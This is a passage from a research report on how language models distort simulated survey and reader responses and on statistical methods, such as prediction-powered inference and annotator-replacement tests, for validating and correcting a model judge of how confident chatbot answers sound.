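The models did much better at predicting which brand people would choose. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.957 with people's choices across brands and promotions, and it also matched the shares of the less popular brands well. Models therefore don't always lose variety, but one that does well on one question may still do poorly on another in the same survey.

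The missing variety may come partly from how models produce answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that answered the same question 200 times and chose option A every time. When asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it correctly gave 70% for A and 30% for B. Asking a model once how a hundred readers would respond may therefore produce more variety than asking it a hundred times to respond as one reader.

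How much the variety narrows also depends on the model. Park and colleagues found little narrowing when they gave demographic profiles to GPT-4o, a much older model than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Groups that are too uniform and too far apart

Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that language models flatten identity groups, making people who share a label sound too much alike. Other studies report that models exaggerate the differences between groups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found both effects at once in three American political surveys.

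Their most extreme case was GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent OpenAI model. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 2.23 times the human gap, and the standard deviation within each party was only 0.41 times the human one. To see the effect, suppose two equally large parties average 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each. The share of the variance that party explains is

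R² = (gap/2)² / [(gap/2)² + SD²]

which is 10% for people. With the gap and the spread changed as in GPT-6.1-Sol's answers, it becomes 77%. Yet the overall standard deviation falls only from 1.58 to 1.27, about 80% of the human value, because the wider gap between the parties hides most of the lost variety within them. A researcher who checked only the overall spread would miss most of the problem.

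Chen and colleagues found even larger errors on some questions. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The researchers also tested using simulated answers to choose which group a company should target, and the choice was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases.

A developer might similarly ask whether older users or non-native speakers find an AI's hedges more confident than other users do. None of these surveys covers that question, but if simulated readers behave like simulated voters, their answers will tend to show a large difference between groups whether or not one exists. The developer could then adapt the chatbot to a stereotype.

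### Answers that fit together too well

Most people's political opinions are only loosely connected. Someone who supports strict climate policy may hold almost any view on health care for veterans. In the simulations by Bang and colleagues, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as they are among people. GPT-6.1-Sol again had the highest figure, but it answered all the questions for each simulated person in a single reply, which may have made its answers more consistent than those of the other two models.

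Excess consistency can produce relationships in simulated answers that don't exist in human ones. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a workplace questionnaire as Lithuanian employees. Seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, were absent in the human data, but four of them were statistically significant in the simulated answers.

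In studies of AI answers, the risk of a false conclusion is greatest when the same simulated readers rate several traits. If simulated readers who find an answer confident also find it honest, competent and trustworthy, researchers will conclude that confident wording produces trust, even though people's ratings of these traits could be much less closely linked. Ideally, researchers would measure how closely the traits are linked in human ratings before interpreting the link in simulated ones.

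### Biases that change with the topic

Boelaert and colleagues gave language models questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in *Probable but Not Valid*, the models' answers varied too little and their bias changed from topic to topic. Researchers therefore couldn't correct the answers by subtracting a fixed amount, as they could if every answer were ten points too high.

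Other evidence suggests that accuracy on one set of questions is a poor guide to accuracy on another. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on a European survey in which adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though the improvement varied substantially between questions. Cui and colleagues found lower replication rates for experiments on ethics and race, perhaps because developers train models to be careful about these subjects.

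A model that judges AI answers could therefore be well calibrated on trivia but biased on medical or legal questions. A correction based on human ratings of trivia would not fix that bias, and a benchmark that mixes subjects could hide it if the biases in different subjects cancel out.

### Respondents who know too much

Aher and colleagues had language models simulate people guessing obscure quantities, such as the temperature at which aluminium melts. Real people's guesses vary widely, but most participants simulated by models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer, 660 degrees Celsius. Earlier GPT models didn't show this pattern, so Aher and colleagues suspect that training for truthfulness caused it.

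The problem remains in newer work. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. Given only demographic profiles, the simulated respondents answered too many questions about finance and arithmetic correctly and said "don't know" too rarely. Adding about 175 of each person's survey answers reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

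Simulated choices can be similarly unrealistic. In the economic games that Park and colleagues used, simulated players came closer than people to the choices that earn the most money. Basing the simulations on interviews didn't help, and no prompted simulation predicted individual choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The same interviews had clearly improved predictions of attitudes, so a model that simulates ratings well may not simulate decisions well.

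Excess knowledge is especially harmful in a simulated reader of chatbot answers, because the readers who most need protection are those who can't recognise a mistake. Telling the model to answer as a reader with no medical training may not be enough if its answers still reflect knowledge of which drug is dangerous.

### Newer models and better prompts

More capable models still show these distortions. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated their workplace survey with 47 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the human one in answers to single questions, correlations between questions and differences between groups. The newest model scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain in five of ten product lines, and clearly higher in none.

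The best model had a similarity score of 0.813. A purely statistical method, which learned the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers from other employees, scored 0.824. In a further check, the best models scored higher than a second sample of 100 real people, so at that sample size the score can't show whether a good simulation is worse than real respondents. But a high similarity score doesn't make simulated and real answers interchangeable, because in the original audit a simple classifier could tell each model's answers from people's almost perfectly.

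Changing the procedure has helped only a little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow way of generating respondents with GPT 5.4. The fast way was at least as accurate and needed less computing, but both produced answers that differed meaningfully from people's. In the noodle experiment, asking models to reason before answering made the range of their answers less like the human range.

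### Attempts to restore variety

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to raise the model's temperature, but Bang and colleagues explain why this can seem to fix the problem without doing so. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again, while a simulated person at a high temperature often gives a different one. Randomness also weakens the correlations between questions, which makes the sample look more human even though the simulated people are no more realistic. For example, if two opinions correlate at 0.36 and half of the variance in each answer becomes random, the correlation falls to 0.18.

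On one survey with an open Qwen model, the usual remedies, including instructions to be diverse and invented life stories, left the simulated people only 33% to 59% as consistent over time as real people. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting traits, such as a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and particular issues on which the person disagrees with their party. They then adjusted the answers to match each party's totals among other respondents to the same survey, which favours the method more than using totals from a separate survey would. Consistency on the original survey rose to 95% of the human level, while the error in the correlations stayed about the same as with the usual remedies. The correlations were still less accurate than those from a second human sample would have been, and the gains with GPT-6.1-Sol were only partial.

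Simulations work better when they use real information about people, but this costs more. In the study by Park and colleagues, using interviews and surveys together closed about half of the gap between demographic simulations and people on seven of eight distortions. An open model that they trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers closed a median of 69% across all eight, compared with 28% for training on demographic profiles alone. The trained model still failed in the economic games, where it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

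Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that eleven facts about an employee, such as age, education and job, improved predictions of that person's answers by only 1.0% over the answers of other employees. Age and education may help just as little in predicting how someone reads "I believe". A researcher could instead ask real people to rate a dozen hedges, put those ratings in the prompt, and test whether the model predicts how the same people rate new answers. This would follow the approach of Park and colleagues with much shorter interviews.

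Another option is to change the form of the answer. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method that PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive tested on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The model writes a reaction in its own words, and a program converts it to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The resulting product rankings reached about 90% of the reliability of repeated human surveys, and the spread of ratings was realistic. People often describe tone in words too, so the method could also suit judgments of how confident an AI sounds.

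Researchers can also use a model's probabilities for each point on the scale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 models designed to return such probabilities. Averaged over all employees, the probabilities were much closer to the human answers on each question than single rounded answers were. But these models did worse than most text-generating models at reproducing how answers to different questions are related. The method is therefore more promising for estimating how many readers find one sentence very confident than for simulating how the same readers judge many sentences.

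### Which distortions affect ratings of AI tone

The surveys and experiments in this literature cover politics, values, work and shopping. Only the smaller studies of probability words, wording and reliance provide direct evidence on AI tone, and they address some of the distortions better than others.

| Distortion | Evidence for judgments of AI wording |
|---|---|
| Too little spread | Shown for probability phrases, inferred for whole answers |
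| Groups too uniform and too far apart | Inferred from other surveys |
| Answers too consistent with each other | Inferred from other surveys |
| Bias that changes with the topic | Inferred for ratings, with some support from reliance on different academic subjects |
| Too much knowledge | Shown in a related form, because the truth of a claim affects ratings of its wording |
| Exaggerated effects | Inferred for ratings, with contrary evidence for reliance |

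Belem and colleagues found the clearest case of answers with too little spread, though their method was partly responsible. In their ratings of whole answers, Tao and colleagues filtered out most of the human disagreement that a test of spread would need.

The last row shows that not every distortion carries over. Simulated participants in most social experiments overestimate the effects of treatments, but the models that Wang and Hu tested underestimated the effect of confident wording. In the reliance game of Zhou and colleagues, people relied on very certain phrases 77 percentage points more often than on doubtful ones. The largest gap for any model that Wang and Hu tested was 35 points.

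### What too little spread hides

Suppose a chatbot hedges an answer in which its intrinsic confidence is 0.60. Readers' impressions of the wording average 0.60 too, with a standard deviation of 0.20. By the usual measure the answer is perfectly faithful. But if the impressions follow a bell curve, the share of readers who take the answer to be more than 80% sure is

1 − Φ( (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.20 )

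or about 16%. These are the readers most likely to act on a doubtful answer as if it were solid. A panel of simulated readers with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.05 would contain almost none of them, about three in 100,000.

The table repeats the calculation with the amounts of narrowing that the survey studies found. It assumes that ratings of tone would narrow as much as survey answers do, which nobody has tested.

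| Readers | Standard deviation | Share above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | 15.9% |
| Simulated from interviews and surveys (0.87 of human spread) | 0.17 | 12.5% |
| Simulated from demographic profiles (0.70) | 0.14 | 7.7% |
| Simulated by GPT-6.1-Sol within one party (0.41) | 0.08 | 0.7% |

Even the moderate loss of variety in simulations based on demographic profiles would hide half of the readers who overestimate the answer, or about 80,000 people in a service with a million users.

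Too little variety among simulated readers can also exaggerate a risk. If readers accept any answer that sounds more than 50% sure, 69% of real readers would accept this one, compared with 98% of simulated readers whose impressions have a standard deviation of 0.05. The simulated acceptance rate is too low when the threshold is above the average impression and too high when it is below, so no single correction works for both cases.

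A developer who relies on a judge that returns only averages can choose the wording that misleads more readers. Suppose readers' estimates of how sure the AI is average 0.60 for one hedge, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 0.62 for a clearer one, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The first hedge looks slightly more cautious, but 16% of its readers would think the AI was more than 80% sure, compared with about 1% for the second.

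Simulated readers need to be consistent from one answer to the next, even when their ratings of each answer have the right spread. If ten answers use the same hedge and people interpret it consistently, as Budescu and Wallsten found for probability phrases, the same 16% of readers will overestimate the chatbot's confidence in all ten. If a researcher creates the spread by raising the model's temperature, each simulated reader has a separate 16% chance of overestimating it in each answer, and 82% of them will do so at least once. Both panels produce the same distribution of ratings for each answer. But the first has a small group of users who consistently misread the chatbot and might benefit from a numerical confidence score, while the second makes it look as if most users misread it occasionally.

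## Statistical methods for testing and correcting a model judge

Most of the studies so far compare a judge with people on one set of texts and then trust its scores on others. Hullman and colleagues call this validate-then-simulate. They contrast it with statistical calibration, in which people rate a small sample of the texts under study and researchers use those ratings to correct the judge's results. "Calibration" here means correcting for the judge's errors, not matching a chatbot's confidence to its accuracy.

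### Why one successful comparison is not enough

A judge may have seen the validation texts during training, and it has probably seen the published surveys of probability words. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually can't rule out prior exposure. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants. Only one of those studies tested its models on new scenarios.

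Errors can also be small on average and still distort a comparison. Suppose a judge scores chatbot A's answers three points too high and chatbot B's three points too low. Over equal numbers of answers its average error is zero, but the measured difference between the chatbots is off by six points. In general, if Z is the feature a researcher is studying and e is the judge's error, using the judge shifts the estimated effect of Z by

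Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z)

which is zero only if the errors are uncorrelated with Z. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a model labeled 90% of items correctly. A regression on those labels was still off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A judge that gives false claims lower scores makes this kind of error whenever two chatbots differ in accuracy.

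Researchers can get a statistical guarantee about a model judge's error if they limit the claim to a fixed collection of texts. They draw texts from it at random for people to rate, use one part of that sample to choose the judge's prompt, and measure the judge's error on the other part. The result holds for the whole collection, within sampling error, even if the judge has memorized some of the texts. The guarantee doesn't extend to texts from later chatbots or on new subjects.

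### Leaving out one reader at a time

There is no agreed level of correlation with human ratings at which a model judge is good enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the judge with individual members of the human panel. The test needs ratings from at least three people on the same set of texts, usually 50 to 100.

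1. Leave out one reader. For each text, measure how far that reader's score is from the other readers' scores, using the root mean squared difference.
2. Measure how far the judge's score is from the same readers' scores.
3. Count the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the reader (call it a) and the share on which the reader is at least as close as the judge (b). Ties count toward both.
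4. Test whether a is significantly greater than b − ε, where ε is a margin that reflects how much cheaper the judge is.
5. Repeat this for every reader, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With a margin of 0.2 and enough texts, a judge can pass even if it is closer on only 45% of the texts and the reader is closer on 55%. They tested six models on ten datasets, none about perceived confidence. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

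When the test uses squared differences, the score that counts as closer is always the one nearer to the average of the remaining readers. Five people scored the sentence about October 2021, from the beginning of this report, at 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65. The table gives the distance from the remaining readers' average for each reader and for two invented judges.

| Reader left out | Average of the other four | Reader's distance | Judge that answers 55 | Judge that answers 60 |
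|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 60 | 53.75 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 65 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for any set of ratings, a judge that returns the panel's average never loses to a reader under their test, so the ideal judge has no spread around that average. A judge that behaved exactly like another panel member would do much worse. It would be closer to the rest of the panel than a given reader is only about half the time. With 100 texts, few ties and a margin of 0.1, it would beat that reader in only 26% of tests, even before the correction. The test therefore suits a judge that estimates the average reader and is the wrong one for a simulated panel.

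The judge that answers 60 is closer than three of the readers, ties with one and is further off than one. If it scored every text five points too high, as it does here, it would pass the test easily. Individual readers are often more than five points from the average, but their deviations mostly cancel over a panel, while the judge's error stays at five points however many texts it scores. Passing the test therefore justifies replacing one reader in a panel, but not replacing the whole panel in a faithfulness score, where a constant error matters.

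A poor judge can also pass the test when human ratings are lopsided. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score of 5 for consistency. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass, and they propose giving the rarer scores more weight. Ratings of a chatbot that nearly always writes plain, confident prose could be just as lopsided.

### Swapping a model's rating into the panel

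Crowd workers often rate only a few texts each, so researchers can't track one reader's ratings across the whole set. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version for this situation that works without a record of who gave which rating.

The test draws a random set of texts from the sample, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It then makes a copy of this panel in which the model's rating replaces one of the three, and computes the agreement within each version. Omar and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The whole procedure repeats a few hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

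R(mixed) + 0.1 × (1 − R(human)) > R(human)

where R is the agreement. If people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56.

In simulations where the model was more accurate than the people, it passed the test 88% of the time with 100 texts and 98% with 200. On real data, models that passed with 300 texts typically needed about 110 to pass. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

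Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompts for each combination. The second figure is somewhat inflated because each model had several attempts on the same texts. No model passed with the default prompt on a set of persuasive arguments from Anthropic, probably the closest of the 20 datasets to perceived confidence. Human agreement about persuasiveness was 0.31, and replacing one rating with a model's lowered it to 0.18 or less.

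Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other, because the margin grows with human disagreement. A model that answers at random starts to pass when human agreement falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

Like the older test, this one passes a judge that removes the differences among readers, because such a judge raises agreement. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter variant that also fails a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This variant needs far more data. With 300 texts, it passed a model exactly as accurate as a person only 52% of the time. It also uses only one model rating per text, so it can't show whether 20 simulated readers would differ from one another. A model could pass if its scores missed the average by about as much as a typical reader's, even if it gave the same text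 the same score every time.

Researchers can also run the test separately for different groups of readers. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with everyone's ratings pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed in two other groups. All the failures were by narrow margins, and with 13 tests per model, some could be due to chance. Still, a developer whose chatbot serves a particular group has reason to test the judge on that group.

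### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Both tests end in a yes or a no. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets researchers use a judge that would fail. Suppose they want the average perceived confidence of a large collection of answers. The judge scores all of them, and people also rate a small random sample. The estimate is

average = J(N) + [ H(n) − J(n) ]

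where J(N) is the judge's average on the N answers that only it has scored, and H(n) and J(n) are the human and judge averages on the n answers that both have scored. If the judge averages 72 on 5,000 answers, and on the other 200 the judge averages 70 and people 63, the estimate is 72 + (63 − 70) = 65.

The correction works because both groups of answers come from the same collection. The judge's expected average is the same in both, so it cancels out and leaves the human average, however biased the judge is. The estimate is two points higher than the 63 from people alone because the judge happened to give the 200 sampled answers slightly lower confidence scores than the rest.

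A noisy judge can make this estimate less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. Researchers therefore usually tune how much weight it gets:

average = H(n) + λ × [ J(N) − J(n) ]

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. If ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores, and σ(H) and σ(J) are their standard deviations, the variance is smallest when

λ = ρ × [σ(H) / σ(J)] × N / (n + N)

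The variance of the estimate is then

[σ(H)² / n] × [ 1 − ρ² × N / (n + N) ]

The first factor is the variance with people alone, and the second is the judge's contribution. Dividing n by the second factor gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of human-rated answers that would have been equally precise without a judge. For n = 200, N = 5,000 and a correlation of 0.65, it is

200 / (1 − 0.65² × 5,000 / 5,200) ≈ 337

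The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The column without tuning assumes that the judge's scores vary as much as people's.

| Correlation | Effective sample without tuning | Effective sample with tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 125 | 210 |
| 0.40 | 161 | 236 |
| 0.65 | 270 | 337 |
| 0.90 | 833 | 904 |

The best judges' correlations with human ratings were about 0.65 on long texts and almost 0.90 on short hedged answers. But the relevant correlation is the one for the answers under study. If those answers all sound similarly confident, range restriction could lower the correlation to 0.40, and using the judge would be equivalent to adding only 36 human-rated answers.

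Scoring more answers with the judge soon adds little. With a correlation of 0.65, unlimited judge scores would raise the effective sample size only from 337 to 346, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human ratings. A constant bias does not reduce the effective sample size, so the hypothetical judge that always scored ten points too high would be ideal here.

If human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 200 human ratings alone give a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The tuned correction reduces it to 2.1 if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.65 with human scores, and to 1.3 if the correlation is 0.90. The judge's 5,000 scores alone would give a margin of 0.6, but the estimate would be centered on 72, which is probably several points too high.

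*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule for planning studies. Using a model judge reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of roughly ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings. A correlation of 0.65 therefore reduces the number by about 42%. The formulas become unreliable with fewer than about 20 human-rated cases.

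### Experiments with people and models

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the same idea to experiments. It treats people as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. A researcher could use this design with a few hundred people and several thousand simulated readers to measure how much a hedge lowers perceived confidence.

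The gains have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample to at most 11,275. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Individual moral decisions are hard to predict, and Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains for labeling text, where people disagree less. Perceived confidence probably falls in between, since readers often agree on which answers sound surer but not on the numbers they assign.

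Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work through an example in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a guide to their software. The budget is $5,000, each human response costs $5, and each prediction costs one cent. The best plan recruits 970 people and simulates 7,500 more, spending 97% of the budget on people. Its expected standard error is 28% lower than with 1,000 people and no model. The example uses artificial data in which the predictions correlate with real responses at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so many real studies would gain less.

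The guide's artificial experiment also shows how much estimates can vary. The true effect is 0.30, but the human data alone give 0.50, and six ways of adding the predictions give estimates between 0.15 and 0.37. Methods like these are right on average, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off. Researchers should choose the method before they see the results, or they may be tempted to report whichever estimate they like best.

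### What the correction assumes

The main assumption is that the human-rated answers are a random sample of the answers under study. Suppose a judge scores short answers two points too high and long ones 12 points too high. If half the answers are short and half are long, the average error is seven points. If people rate only the short ones because they are quicker to read, the untuned correction removes two points and leaves an error of five. Researchers can oversample some answers, such as false ones, if they know each answer's chance of selection and weight the ratings accordingly.

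The judge must also be independent of the human ratings. If researchers choose the prompt that agrees best with the 200 ratings, or use some of them as worked examples, the judge's errors on those answers will be unusually small and the correction will be too weak. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of answers avoids this. Tuning λ on the same ratings causes a milder version of the problem. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend estimating λ on one half of the data and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves.

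The raters have to represent the readers of interest, and there have to be enough of them. Suppose the same five people rate all 200 answers, and readers' personal tendencies to score high or low have a standard deviation of eight points. These tendencies give the five raters' average a standard error of 8/√5, or about 3.6 points, which neither more answers nor a better judge can reduce. The standard formulas ignore this uncertainty because they treat every rating as independent. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* lists clustered data like this as future work.

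When many readers are available, the best number of ratings per answer depends on the goal. Suppose a budget covers 1,000 ratings, and ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points between answers and 10 points between readers of the same answer. One rating for each of 1,000 answers gives the overall average a standard error of 0.65 points, compared with 1.31 points for five ratings of each of 200 answers. But a researcher needs several ratings per answer to measure how much readers disagree or to run either of the replacement tests.

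Because the faithfulness score uses absolute differences, correcting the judge's average rating doesn't correct the score. Researchers can instead compute faithfulness twice for each human-rated answer, once with human ratings and once with the judge's, and use the average difference as the correction. This requires several human ratings per answer, because random disagreement among readers also lowers the score computed from human ratings. If readers differ by ten points, a perfectly faithful model scores about 0.92 with one reader per answer and 0.96 with five.

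The same formula can also estimate a share, such as the share of readers who think the chatbot is more than 80% sure, if researchers replace each rating with 1 if it is above 80 and 0 otherwise. If the share is 8% among simulated readers over the whole collection, and 9% among simulated readers but 16% among human readers on the human-rated sample, the untuned estimate is 8 + (16 − 9) = 15%. This recovers the share of overconfident readings that a panel with too little spread would miss, but only for the whole collection, not for any single answer. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) extends the method to use a model's whole predicted distribution instead of one number, which would suit a judge that estimates how readers' impressions vary.

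### Modeling the gap on single answers

Prediction-powered inference corrects totals and leaves the judge's score for each answer as it was. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, correct the individual scores with a method called Bridge. They assume that every answer has an underlying human score, and that the judge's underlying score is a distorted copy of it:

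Z(judge) = β × Z(human) + γ × X

Here X is a feature, such as length, that might affect the judge differently from people, and γ is the size of that difference. A statistical model can include several features.

To fit the model, researchers first obtain the judge's probability for each possible score, either directly from the judge or by asking it many times. They convert those probabilities into one underlying number per answer. Then they use a small set of human ratings to fit an ordinal logistic regression, a standard model for ordered scores, which predicts the human rating from that number and the features.

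Suppose readers answer yes or no when asked whether an answer sounds sure, and the chance of a yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−Z)). An answer with a human score of Z = 1 then gets a yes from 73% of readers. If β = 1 and the judge subtracts 0.8 when an answer is false (γ = −0.8), it gives the same wording in a false answer a score of 0.2, which corresponds to 55%. Once researchers have estimated γ, they can add 0.8 back to the judge's score for every false answer.

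Bridge also tests each γ for significance, so it can show which features the judge treats differently than people do. For a feature such as length, which also affects readers, Bridge measures only how much its effect on the judge differs from its effect on people.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on two benchmarks of general answer quality and found that it brought the judges closer to human ratings. Predictions improved even without any features. Nobody seems to have applied Bridge to perceived confidence, where the obvious feature to include would be whether the claim is true. Researchers who don't know which answers are false could use the judge's own verdict on whether each claim is true.

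Bridge finds only the gaps between model and human ratings that researchers think to test for, and its corrections are right only if the assumed form of the distortion is roughly right. Prediction-powered inference doesn't depend on that assumption. The two methods work well together because scores corrected by Bridge should correlate better with human ratings and so increase the effective sample size. Researchers would have to fit Bridge on different human ratings from those used in the final correction.

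### A validation study for perceived confidence

Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbots sounds more confident to its customers. It sets aside a few dozen answers for choosing the judge and the prompt, which leaves 5,200, half from each chatbot. It then has people rate 100 randomly chosen answers from each chatbot and has the judge score all 5,200.

Five readers rate each of the 200 answers. They should resemble the company's customers, and no reader should rate more than about 20 texts. The readers and the model judge need the same instructions, example scores and rule for handling refusals. The company should choose its attention checks in advance and keep every rating that passes them, even if it differs widely from the others.

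The company uses a second set of texts to test whether truth affects the judge's scores. It writes each of 100 facts in the four versions described earlier, which combine plain or hedged wording with a true or false claim. Three readers rate each version, and no reader sees two versions of the same fact. The company leaves these 400 texts out of the correction for the two chatbots because they are not a random sample of real answers.

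The first result to report is the signed error for each chatbot, which is the average of the judge's score minus the human score. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the judge correlates with people at 0.65, the errors on single answers have a standard deviation of about 17 points. With 100 answers, the signed error then has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, which is too wide to show that the judge is within three points of people, even if it has no bias. With 400 answers, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points. The company should decide beforehand how large an error it can tolerate.

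The company can report corrected averages whatever the signed errors are. Under the same assumptions, the margin for the difference between the chatbots is 5.5 points with the human ratings alone and 4.3 when the judge is also used. This study will not detect a difference of only two or three points. A margin of two points would require about 500 human-rated answers per chatbot.

The company also needs to report errors within bands of low, medium and high confidence, and in points as well as correlations, because the narrow range of scores within a band tends to lower correlations (range restriction). However, sorting the answers by their human scores biases the error estimates. Some answers land in the low band partly because their five readers happened to be skeptical. If the overall average is 65, the low band averages 40 and the panel's average has a reliability of 0.8, the expected true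 score in that band is 65 + 0.8 × (40 − 65) = 45. A perfect judge would therefore appear to score these answers five points too high. The company can avoid this bias by using three readers to sort the answers and the other two to measure the error.

If the company plans to use simulated readers, it should compare the spread of their scores on each answer, and the share of scores above 80, with those of the five real readers. It should also ask some of the real readers to rate the same answers again a week later. If different people's scores for one answer have a variance of 225, and one person's repeated scores have a variance of 75, then the remaining 150, or two-thirds of the variance, comes from lasting differences between readers. The simulated readers' scores should show about the same split.

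The judge needs retesting too. Running it twice on the same answers measures its randomness. When the provider replaces the model, the company can have the new version score the 200 human-rated answers, without recruiting new readers. If the two versions' scores typically differ by eight points in either direction, 200 answers are enough to estimate any overall shift to within about 1.1 points. A new chatbot or subject does require new readers, because the judge may make different errors on answers the first panel never saw.
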